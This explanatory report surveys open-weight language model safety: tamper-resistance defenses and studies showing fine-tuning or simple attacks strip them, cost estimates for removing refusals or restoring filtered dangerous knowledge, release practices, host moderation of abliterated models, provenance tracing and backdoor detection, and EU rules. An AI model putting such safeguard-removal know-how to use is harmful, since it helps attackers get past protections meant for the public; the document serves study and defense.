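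Suppose an ordinary model has a harm score of 0.70 after an attack and has lost no usefulness, while a hardened version has a harm score of 0.30 and has lost 0.10. If λ is 2, the totals are 0.70 and 0.50, so the developer should choose the hardened version. If λ is 5, the hardened version's total rises to 0.80, so the ordinary model is the better choice. Someone has to choose λ, and that choice sets how much usefulness is worth giving up for safety.

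*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method of this kind, TAR ("tampering attack resistance"). In an inner loop, the software copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on harmful material for 64 steps, as an attacker would. In an outer loop, it measures how harmful the copy has become, then adjusts the original weights slightly so that the same attack would achieve less, while preserving the model's performance on harmless text. The process repeats for 750 rounds, with each new attack starting from the adjusted model. Calculating exactly how a change to the original weights would affect the model after 64 steps of fine-tuning would take a great deal of computation, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights.

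The choice of H made a great difference. Training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token eventually worked throughout the simulated attack. The more obvious choice, making the attacker's training error as large as possible, worked less well. The model learned to produce huge errors for the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered quickly.

They then tried to restore dangerous knowledge in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions the model answered correctly, where guessing would score 25%.

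| Subject | No safeguard | Best earlier method, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge without TAR | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

This result was striking at the time because some researchers had considered the problem unsolvable. But the average loss of 10.6 points in general knowledge is more than most developers would accept. TAR was also much less successful at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% with the ordinary model.

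### How the defenses fail

A developer must choose a defense before release, while an attacker can study the published weights and then decide how long to train. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the attacker keeps training. They reviewed 15 defenses and found two general strategies. Some defenses are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behavior, and others are meant to make its general ability collapse if it does, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

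The researchers applied six of these defenses to four open-weight models and attacked each combination at three training speeds, in 72 runs of 3,375 steps. In every run, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the highest speed, the six defended versions of Llama 3.1 finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended version finished at 0.528.

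A defense called VAA did better than the rest. It kept harmfulness below 0.07 on a model named Zephyr, but Zephyr scored only 0.425 for general ability with the defense, compared with 0.664 without it. On Qwen3, VAA didn't prevent the rise in harmfulness, but in the fastest attack the model's general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, so the attacker would have gained little. The study ran each attack once, with a single set of harmful examples, so small differences between defenses may be due to chance, but the change in the same direction across all 72 runs is much less likely to be.

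Developers could respond by simulating longer attacks, but they would have to run every simulated step many times. If each of TAR's 750 rounds runs one full attack of 64 steps, the total is 48,000 steps. Simulating a 3,375-step attack in every round would take about 2.5 million steps, while a real attacker would run those 3,375 steps only once.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a way to reduce this computation. The method, PATCHER, runs one long simulated attack, records how far it moved the weights, and reuses that shift for many rounds of defense. In tests on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the results depended heavily on the attacker's data. After an attack with one set of harmful examples, the model defended with PATCHER gave harmful answers 18.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the model given ordinary safety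 training. With another set, the rates were 71.4% and 76.1%. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in the same experiments.

An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested TAR and the self-destructing defense SEAM against two simple, well-known attacks that involve no further training. The attacks raised the rate of harmful answers, which was below 10% in most cases, to between 16% and 96%. With Llama 3.1 8B, SEAM's rate rose from at most 2% to between 73% and 96%, depending on the set of requests. TAR did better, with rates of 26% to 62% after the attacks.

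These figures overstate the strength of a single attack, because the researchers counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 variations worked. But a much smaller number of well-chosen variations was nearly as effective. According to Kuo and colleagues, the attacks work because the defenses make refusals harder to train away but don't remove the harmful knowledge the model gained in pretraining. Adding one of the attacks to the safety training reduced the attacks' success by only 10% to 20%.

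### Cost as the measure of success

Enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the useful measure of a defense is how much computing power, data and skill an attacker needs to defeat it.

Computing is the smallest obstacle. The attack that O'Brien's filtered models withstood for up to 10,000 steps used

6 × 6.9 billion weights × 305 million tokens ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

A processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would finish in about nine hours. Maiwald and colleagues arrive at a similar figure and estimate that someone with a suitable dataset could reverse the filtering for less than $100. That is still far more than it takes to undo most safeguards added after pretraining. Bengio and colleagues note in their 2025 update that attackers have used fewer than 100 examples to reverse "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge a model already has. According to Casper and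 colleagues, outside testers have usually needed no more than several hundred steps to defeat the best methods of this type.

Data may be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien's team attacked its models with an existing research collection that, together with its test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to produce. They think an attacker starting from nothing might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help, and that truly dangerous material would be even harder to assemble. Nobody knows how good the data has to be. Data is also easier to get in some fields than in others. Maiwald and colleagues took their proteins from a standard research database, and programming exercises about security are easy to find.

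Undoing data filtering takes more skill than removing refusals. Anyone can run an automated tool that removes a model's refusals, but it can't supply knowledge the model never had. To add that knowledge, an attacker has to choose the material, run the training and check whether the model's answers are right. This is difficult for a novice who wanted the model because they didn't know the subject.

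All these costs fall on the first person to succeed. If that person publishes the result, everyone else can download it. The hobbyists who publish versions without refusals have little reason to spend thousands of dollars on restoring knowledge of pathogens, and someone who wanted to build a weapon would have good reason to keep the result private. A restored hacking ability seems more likely to spread, because security professionals would want it too.

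Resistance to harmful fine-tuning is a matter of degree, so a developer can't report it as a pass or a fail. Zloczower and colleagues recommend plotting harmfulness and general ability as the attack continues, alongside an unprotected model under the same attack, to show how long the defense delayed the attacker. *DETER* (2026) studies whether developers can use the data that filtering excludes during pretraining to make a model harder to fine-tune than filtering alone does. It measures how much training an attacker needs to match a model trained on unfiltered data. It tunes the attack first, because a poorly tuned attack would make any defense look strong.

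Even an expensive safeguard does not raise an attacker's costs if the attacker can download another model with the same skill for free. On Moonshot's own hacking test, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, almost five points more than K3.1 Pro after the cuts.

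## How has fast copying changed the way models are released?

Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer's last chance to control a model is in deciding when and how to publish it. Developers tried to limit who could have a strong model in 2019 and again in 2023, but by 2026 some were preparing for everyone to have it on the same day. This change is partly due to fast copying, but also to competition for customers and the rivalry between the United States and China, and the three causes are hard to separate.

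### From restricted access to launch day

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger and larger versions over the next nine months. In August, two recent graduates published their own full-size model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original in November. It had planned to release the model in stages, so the copy doesn't explain its decision, but withholding the weights had delayed public access to a model of that size by only six months.

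The Interconnects article *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* treats the alarm over GPT-2 as false, and likewise the alarm when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. It is right that the early warnings were exaggerated, though GPT-2 could not have attacked a computer network. The article also calls it a blessing that open-weight models take 6 to 18 months to match a closed model's new capability. More recent measurements put the lag at 3 to 10 months.

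In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of LLaMA, in sizes up to 65 billion parameters, only to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted the files on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but too many people already had them, and by mid-March programmers were running the smallest version on laptops. When Meta released Llama 2 that July, it let almost anyone download the model and use it commercially.

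The leak of the first Llama model's weights probably influenced Meta's decision to release Llama 2 openly, since requiring applications for access had not kept the weights private for even a month. But Meta makes its money from advertising, so it had less to lose than OpenAI by giving a model away and might have released Llama 2 openly anyway.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under a licence with almost no conditions. Later that month, when asked about publishing weights, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history", but that some of his colleagues disagreed. His answer, which the programmer Simon Willison reposted on his blog, didn't mention DeepSeek.

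OpenAI then postponed its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, twice. In June 2025, according to ActuIA, Altman attributed the first delay to an unexpected research advance. On 12 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he said OpenAI needed more time for safety tests. "This one can't be deprecated," wrote Aidan Clark, who led the research, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI used the time for testing, as its published results include comparisons with Kimi K2, which Moonshot had released the day before the second postponement. The weights came out on 5 August, about three weeks late.

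Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 without a safety evaluation. Independent researchers published one in April and found the model competitive with leading closed models on structured cybersecurity tasks, the newsletter Risky Biz reported. By then, people had been downloading the weights for more than two months.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 six months after K2.5, in a coordinated launch. Hugging Face put up a page with a countdown clock and offered to email people when the weights were public. The vLLM project had its software ready for the same day. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that when the weights appeared, seven companies were already selling access to K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Moonshot also published a technical report and three of its training tools, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First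 Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). Moonshot was helping people copy its model, which Meta had tried to prevent with LLaMA in 2023.

### What the licences restrict

Licences became much looser after LLaMA. Those for the largest Chinese models have since added new conditions, but these protect the developer's income and reputation more than public safety.

| Model | Released | Main conditions |
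|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | Approved researchers only, no commercial use |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Commercial use allowed, but companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Almost none (MIT licence) |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name |
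| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Few (Apache 2.0 licence and a usage policy) |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Companies that sell access to models and take in over $20 million a year need an agreement with Moonshot |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | The same naming rule as K2, and hosting or coding services with over $50 million a year need a separate licence |

Moonshot's licence terms became much stricter within a year. K2's licence only required companies with revenue above the equivalent of $240 million a year to display the model's name. K3's licence requires hosting companies with revenue above $20 million a year to negotiate with Moonshot before any commercial use. Yicai described K3's licence as a modified MIT licence, but Willison notes that Moonshot had dropped that name and calls the model "open weight", not "open source".

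Kimi K3.1 Pro has a naming rule and a rule for hosting companies, according to Metro Libre. Neither rule would apply to a hobbyist who removes the model's refusals and gives the result away. Moonshot could require safeguards in its agreements with large hosting companies, but outsiders may never find out whether it does. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* similarly complains that an American cloud provider would have to accept terms its customers might never see.

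### Eleven days and twelve days

Moonshot AI now offers its largest models as a hosted service before it publishes the weights. It launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights for 27 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *China’s Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026). It launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. The company met both dates, so outsiders had 11 days to test K3 and 12 days to test K3.1 Pro before the weights were released.

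Government testers evaluated K3 during the 11 days before Moonshot published the model's weights. On the seventh day, UK AISI and CAISI released a joint assessment that put K3 well behind the best American models at hacking. But they called the results preliminary, and UK AISI planned to run the fuller tests it had given earlier open-weight models only after the weights were published, when the results could no longer affect the release.

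The joint assessment also covered only what K3 could do in a cyberattack. Anzen Research, a little-known group that audited K3 after the release, points out that nobody had checked beforehand whether the model tended to behave in ways its users didn't intend. In Anzen's own tests, the rate of such behavior differed several-fold between two configurations, so a quick check of only one could easily have misled testers.

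No outside test of K3.1 Pro is known from its 12 days. Moonshot's comparison of versions with and without hacking data is useful, but nobody outside the company has verified it.

Twelve days is enough for a limited test but probably too short for a thorough one, since even testing how easily the safeguards can be removed could take a few weeks. Slow publication can also undo the benefit of testing quickly. According to Just Security, CAISI, the American testing body, examined DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department then left the results unpublished for months.

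The wait also has commercial uses. For 11 days, anyone who wanted K3 had to buy access through Moonshot, and software projects and hosting companies could prepare for the launch. Moonshot may have chosen the length of the wait for these reasons alone. It could still let safety testers work with the weights during that time, since it already works with toolmakers before a release.

Promising a release date makes a delay more embarrassing but doesn't rule one out. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss within days of its planned launch. Two days before K3's release, 230 people had signed up on Hugging Face to wait for it, and several companies had prepared to sell it. The joint assessment gave Moonshot little reason to stop, so nobody knows whether a worse result would have changed its plans. A developer could avoid the pressure of a fixed date by promising to publish after certain tests instead, as Thinking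 Machines Lab did with Inkling 2 Small.

### Does the race lower standards?

Developers have a reason to release models quickly, because a leading open-weight model doesn't lead for long. Moonshot's K3 scored 60 on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Alibaba unveiled Qwen3.8-Max on 2 August and published its weights within a week, and that the model scored 58. On 14 August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which also scored 60. If Moonshot had postponed K3's weights by three weeks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, GLM-5.3 would have come out first.

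It is less clear that releasing a model first wins users. OpenAI released gpt-oss late, and it still drew millions of downloads a month. Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Yet Alibaba had never published one of its top "Max" models before August 2026. Companies with closed models also race to release them, so ordinary competition for customers could explain much of the hurry.

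Derivatives give developers another reason to publish. Once thousands of people have fine-tuned a model, compressed it and written software for it, it becomes easier for the next user to choose than a rival's. In TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*, the Gartner analyst Arun Chandrasekaran said that K2's open licence and low prices would help Moonshot attract developers around the world. But hobbyists mostly modify models small enough to run at home, and few can run or modify one as large as K3. A company that wants many derivatives therefore has a stronger reason to publish small models than to publish its most capable one. Alibaba's licences fit this pattern. The company released the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 under the standard Apache 2.0 licence and kept the extra conditions for Qwen3.8-Max.

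A rival's release can also make a developer's own release look safer. OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines Lab all used this argument when they published weights. Thinking Machines Lab wrote that defenders already had to deal with models at least as capable as Inkling. This pressure to release doesn't depend on commercial competition, because a non-profit with no customers could reason the same way. It also doesn't always lead to a quick release. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss even though Moonshot had just published the trillion-parameter K2, which OpenAI could have used to argue that waiting was pointless.

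Developers might also give up on safeguards if they expect volunteers to remove them within hours. This could explain why K2.5 was released without a safety evaluation, but haste would explain it equally well. Other developers have changed their safeguards instead of abandoning them. Thinking Machines Lab is studying whether it can keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, as Moonshot tried to do with hacking material for K3.1 Pro. Moonshot may have been partly influenced by expected regulation, since it announced the cuts about a week after China proposed export controls on AI that generates malware, as The Indian Express reported.

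Comparison with rivals' models is the best supported of these pressures, because developers have cited it in their release decisions. The evidence for the others is mostly timing, and companies had plenty of other reasons to publish when they did.

Moonshot needed to win back users when it released K2 in July 2025. Its Kimi app had fallen from third place among Chinese AI products in August 2024 to seventh by June 2025, after DeepSeek released its cheap models, according to a Reuters story retold in Компьютерное Обозрение's *Китайська Moonshot AI оновила відкрито-ресурсну модель, конкуруючи з DeepSeek*. Reuters also described open releases as a way for Chinese companies to show what they can do, gain influence abroad and resist American efforts to hold back China's technology. David Nicholson, an analyst at Futurum Group, told TechTarget that K2 might be an attempt to undermine the American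 market, and compared cheap open models to dumping, or selling goods abroad for less than they cost to make.

National rivalry also shapes the American debate. K3's debut prompted American companies to campaign for open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In their letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the companies warn that "premature restrictions" would drive innovation overseas. The letter was dated 24 July, three days before Moonshot published K3's weights, and 235 companies eventually signed it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Many of them stand to gain from open weights. For example, NVIDIA sells the processors that run the models, and Hugging Face hosts the files.

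### Strong models kept private

Some developers have become more selective, and perhaps more cautious, about which weights they publish. On 16 November 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights, though it promised open versions of smaller models in the series. Three months earlier, it had published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max.

That was less of a reversal than it looks, because Qwen3.8-Max was the exception. Alibaba had kept every earlier Max model private since the line began in January 2025. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* describes a shift toward closed models earlier in 2026, when Alibaba also began charging for its coding tool. The downloadable Qwen3.8-Max that Alibaba published in August can't handle images or a million tokens of text, while the version on Alibaba's own servers can do both, so customers who need those features have to pay Alibaba.

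Safety may have played a part in Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max private. Alibaba filtered material on cyberattacks out of the training data and added safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*. The Straits Times connects the stronger security measures with recent incidents that raised concern about open-weight models. But filtering makes a model safer to publish, so it doesn't explain the decision. A simpler explanation is that Alibaba wanted to sell access to its best model, and Mint describes the plan as a way for the company to hold on to its flagship while keeping its place in open-weight AI.

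Keeping only the largest model private may also restrict less than it seems to. Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' index, six points below Qwen3.8-Max, although it has about a ninetieth as many parameters and can run on a home computer. If the smaller Qwen4 models come as close to Qwen4-Max, volunteers will soon be able to download and modify models with much of its general ability. Those models may lack Qwen4-Max's most specialized skills, which general scores don't measure well.

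### What developers and researchers recommend

Safety researchers and some developers recommend staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step and watches for problems. Casper and colleagues, one of whom works at Hugging Face, suggest starting with a small group of users and adjusting safeguards before publishing the weights. They checked the documentation of ten popular language model families from 2025 and found no mention of this practice, though some developers may have staged their releases without documenting it.

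Thinking Machines Lab describes the steps in more detail:

- Defenders get early access to the hosted model, so that they can find and fix weaknesses. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview.
- Approved defenders can then fine-tune the model on the developer's servers to build tools that detect or block attacks.
- Approved safety researchers get access to the model's internals.
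- The public uses a monitored version while the developer looks for patterns of misuse.

The developer would publish the weights only if the evidence from these steps supported it, so some models would stay at an earlier step. Fine-tuning on the developer's servers is particularly useful because outsiders can change the model's behavior much as they could with the weights, while the developer can still monitor them and withdraw access. Thinking Machines Lab sells such a service, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

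Moonshot's releases only partly resemble this, because 11 or 12 days of hosted access leave little time to notice how people misuse a model, let alone retrain it.

Casper and colleagues also discuss technical ways to release part of a model. A developer can publish most of the layers and keep the rest on its own server, which lets it refuse service to someone who misuses the model. Each new token then has to travel between the user's computer and the developer's, which slows the model, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Encryption that lets people run a model without seeing its weights is even further from practical use, because it currently works for models with tens of millions of parameters and K3 has tens of thousands of times as many.

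Hugging Face and the other companies that signed the July letter focus more on what happens after release. They acknowledge that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but argue that open weights let many more people find flaws and build defenses. They want safety measures to respond to demonstrated harms. Anthropic, which sells closed models and didn't sign, replied that open weights might well help attackers more than defenders, especially in biology, where a vaccine takes far longer to produce and distribute than an attacker might need to make a virus. It wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

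The two positions differ most over when evidence should count. A developer that waits for demonstrated harm can apply the lesson only to its next release, because people already have the harmful model on their computers. Testing before release avoids that problem but may delay or block a model over a danger that never materializes, as happened with GPT-2. Casper and colleagues think outside researchers could supply better evidence if more developers promised not to take legal action against people who test their safeguards in good faith. Some major open-weight developers still don't consistently offer that protection.

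## What can hosts and lawmakers do about modified versions?

A developer loses control of a model's weights after publishing them, but most copies pass through other organizations before anyone uses them. A host stores the files, a redistributor compresses them, and many people reach the model through a company that runs it or an application built on it. Hosts can make versions without refusals harder to find, but they can't delete copies on other people's disks. Companies that run very large models for customers could do more. Lawmakers have mostly written AI rules for big developers, and those rules rarely apply to a volunteer who fine-tunes a model at home. The main exception is rules on sexual imagery of children or of people who haven't consented.

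### What each party can see and stop

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Download counts, and public derivatives that name the original | Publication, but only beforehand |
| Host | Files, descriptions, accounts and downloads | Downloads from its own site |
| Redistributor | The models it converts and the requests for conversions | Its own copies |
| Inference provider | Customers, payments, the model in use and usually the requests | Access to its service |
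| Application maker | The application's purpose and often its users | Use through that application |
| User | Their own requests and the answers | Their own use |

An inference provider runs models on its own servers and sells access to them, so it can monitor customers and close accounts much as the developer of a closed model can. Writing in CTC Sentinel in July 2026, Hadley proposed extending legal duties to hosts, infrastructure companies and inference providers. He thinks inference providers are especially well placed to make proportionate checks on customers who run modified models at scale, but doesn't specify the checks or the scale. By contrast, a company that only rents out processors may not know which model a customer has loaded.

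This duty would matter most for the largest models, because most people who want a version without refusals would have to buy access to one. An 8-billion-parameter model runs on a laptop without a provider. Hadley also warns that a company in a permissive country could offer a modified version of a leading model to anyone with an account, including customers turned away elsewhere. Checks would also reduce honest customers' privacy, since a provider can't look for misuse without examining what people ask.

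Applications are easier to judge than models because, 10a Labs argues, their public descriptions reveal more about how people use modified models than the models' own pages do. A programmer who publishes a malware generator on GitHub usually describes it as one, so GitHub could remove it without affecting a novelist who uses the same model. Many applications also depend on a single supplier. One family of modified models powers 499 of the 1,643 applications in the 10a Labs census, mainly because Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models, includes that family in its standard catalogue. Ollama could inconvenience the makers of these applications by dropping the family, although they could get the same files elsewhere.

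### Hugging Face's rules and practice

Hugging Face restricts content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026) in ConductAtlas' archive of companies' terms. Another clause, which ConductAtlas labels as a rule for Australian users, requires people to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that an upload could generate child exploitation or pro-terror material. None of the quoted clauses bans a model merely because it doesn't refuse requests, and Hugging Face openly lists thousands of abliterated models.

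According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, anyone can report a repository, which opens a public discussion. Staff can then request changes from the uploader, lower the content's ranking, tag it as unsuitable for some audiences, remove it or suspend the account, according to ConductAtlas. The public discussion lets the uploader and other users respond, but it may also draw attention to a harmful model and discourage reports.

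Enforcement has been patchy even where the rules are clear. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* identified dozens of models made to generate pornographic images of female celebrities, which Hugging Face's policy prohibits. In June 2026, the non-profit AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image-editing applications in Spaces, Hugging Face's cloud service for running models. Seven of them undressed a woman in an AI-generated picture when asked, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

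Hugging Face could do more about Spaces than about downloads, because it runs the applications in Spaces as well as storing them. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically finds Spaces able to produce such images (*Unmoderated by Design*, 2026). The organization believes that such a system would substantially reduce the problem. A similar system for text models would be harder to build. A single test picture can expose an undressing application, but a text model may answer questions about malware and refuse ones about poisons, and a security team may have a good reason to ask about malware.

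### Would removing the redistributors work?

10a Labs finds that the supply of modified models is most concentrated at redistribution, where three accounts made about half of the compressed copies. By its counts, removing those accounts would take down 4,205 copies, far more than removing any three producers would.

The one removal so far suggests that removals would have a limited effect. The second-largest redistributor's account and models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs reports that copies of the account's 936 compressed models remain elsewhere. The census doesn't establish who removed the account or how many of the 936 are still available. But it is plausible that copies remain, because the account compressed models from other people's repositories, and anyone can compress those originals again. To withdraw a model, a host would have to remove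 the original and every copy, then watch for new ones.

Users can also move banned models to another site. In 2025 the image-model site Civitai banned models that depict real people, under pressure from its payment processors. Users organized an archive on the chat service Discord and reuploaded the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai had announced the ban before removing any models and promised uploaders a short grace period to save their work, which also helped the archivists.

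Removals may still deter casual users. The number of applications built on modified models seems to have grown because the models became easier to run, so making them harder to find should reduce that number somewhat.

Banning whole accounts would also remove many ordinary models. The third-largest redistributor made more than 26,000 conversions, of which 364 were copies of modified models, so banning it would remove about 70 other models for each modified one. The largest account would be a better target if, as 10a Labs estimates, modified models make up 80% of its output. But 10a Labs puts the third account's share at 6%, while its own counts imply 1.4%, so these percentages may be unreliable.

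Removing individual models would be fairer, but many of them also have lawful uses, such as summarizing violent evidence for a court. A host could leave such a model online but lower its ranking or require users to identify themselves before downloading it. These steps would discourage casual misuse and burden lawful users less than deletion would, and they seem a better choice unless someone made the model for a plainly criminal purpose.

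### Tracing a model through its weights

A host can't apply a rule about derivatives unless it knows which models are derivatives. On Hugging Face, naming a parent model is optional, and nobody verifies the names given. More than 60% of models list no parent, according to research cited in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). A developer can add a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies the model, but only before release. Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning, quantization, merging or pruning (deleting less important weights) can make current watermarks undetectable.

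The weights themselves are better evidence of a model's origin. Fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly, so a derivative still closely resembles its parent. Models trained separately from random starting values do not resemble each other this way, even if they have the same design and give similar answers.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads weights from the same positions in two models and treats each sample as a long list of numbers, x and y. It then calculates several measures of similarity, including the cosine:

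cos(x, y) = (x · y) ÷ (|x| × |y|)

The result is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool samples only 100 to 300 MB of a 15 GB model, so a scan takes about two minutes and doesn't need a graphics card.

The tool can also estimate how much each parent model contributed to a merged model. If a merge is a weighted average of its parents, a sample from the merge is the same weighted average of samples from the parents, so the tool looks for the percentages that fit best. For one published merge, it estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%, where the maker had used 36%, 34% and 30%. But it needs a list of possible parents, and an incomplete list gives misleading percentages.

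In a test on published models, the tool named the correct parent in all 13 scored cases and made no false matches in 107 comparisons. The test was small, so the true false-match rate could still be almost 3%. At that rate, a site with 2.9 million models could get about 80,000 false matches if it compared each model once. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed derivative, so their tool gives no verdict when the evidence is weak.

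Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can rearrange its weights without changing its answers. Inside each layer, one matrix feeds a set of hidden units and another reads from them. Shuffling the units, and both matrices to match, leaves the output the same but ruins a position-by-position comparison. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid this by multiplying the two matrices together:

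M = W_out × W_in

If P is the shuffle, the new product is (W_out × Pᵀ) × (P × W_in), which equals the old one because Pᵀ × P cancels out. The method then subtracts a pattern that all trained models of this type share and compares what remains. In a test on public models with Llama 2's design, it correctly identified three relatives and seven unrelated models. It requires two models with the same number of layers and width, and it can't determine which came first. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) aims for a finer distinction between models that share a base and those that only belong to the same series.

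None of these methods can detect distillation, because a student model trained from scratch shares no weights with its teacher. A developer who suspects a rival of training on its model's outputs needs other evidence.

Ancestry also doesn't show whether a model refuses harmful requests, since a medical fine-tune of Llama and a version with refusals removed have the same parent. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, instead examine how the weights changed. They subtract the parent's weights from the derivative's, find the directions of largest change, and monitor for unusual activity along them while the model runs. On models that they or other researchers had given hidden backdoors, the method caught 93% to 100% of attempts to use the secret trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary requests. A company that runs a stranger's fine-tune could use this as a safeguard.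 If a host only wants to know whether a model refuses, asking it some test questions would be simpler.

Scanning a whole site is feasible only if the host compares each model with a short list of well-known bases. At two minutes per model, scanning 2.9 million models would take one machine 11 years, or 100 machines 40 days. Checking every pair of models would require more than four trillion comparisons. Casper and colleagues consider a complete family tree of the site's models beyond current methods. They found no mention of provenance methods in the documentation of the ten popular language model families they checked.

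### Who is responsible after a modification?

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the developer, to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act waives some of these duties for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

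Under guidelines the European Commission (2025) published in July, someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

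Hardly any volunteer comes near that threshold. Suppose a developer trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, and a volunteer fine-tunes it on 10 million. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token:

Original training: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

One third of that: 2.1 × 10²⁴

Fine-tuning: 6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸

2.1 × 10²⁴ ÷ 4.2 × 10¹⁸ = 500,000

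The threshold is 500,000 times the computing the volunteer used, and the volunteer would have to train on five trillion tokens to reach it. If the volunteer can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The lower figure is still about 8,000 times what the volunteer used.

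Even very consequential changes can fall below the one-third threshold. DeepSeek used about 147,000 processor-hours to turn V3-Base into R1-Zero and R1, compared with the roughly 2.7 million it reported for pretraining V3. An outside company doing the same work would have used about 5% of the original computing power. Abliteration requires no training. The threshold is based on computing power, which is a poor guide to how much more dangerous a change makes the model.

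The threshold is only an indicative rule of thumb, however, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, and the guidelines themselves aren't binding. In principle, the Commission could decide that removing a very capable model's safeguards had significantly changed its systemic risk, even if doing so took little computing. But the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). This suggests that the Commission isn't targeting hobbyists.

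Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned safety, and others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published adequate summaries of their training data. These powers put pressure on companies that do business in Europe, but not on volunteers who have already downloaded the weights.

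If a modifier does not become a provider, nobody has a model provider's duties for the modified version. The original developer remains responsible for the model it released, a company that builds a product on the modified version has duties for that product, and criminal law applies to anyone who uses the modified version to commit a crime.

### Which laws apply to a volunteer's fine-tune?

| Measure | Main target | Does it apply to a volunteer's fine-tune? |
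|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Model providers | Almost never |
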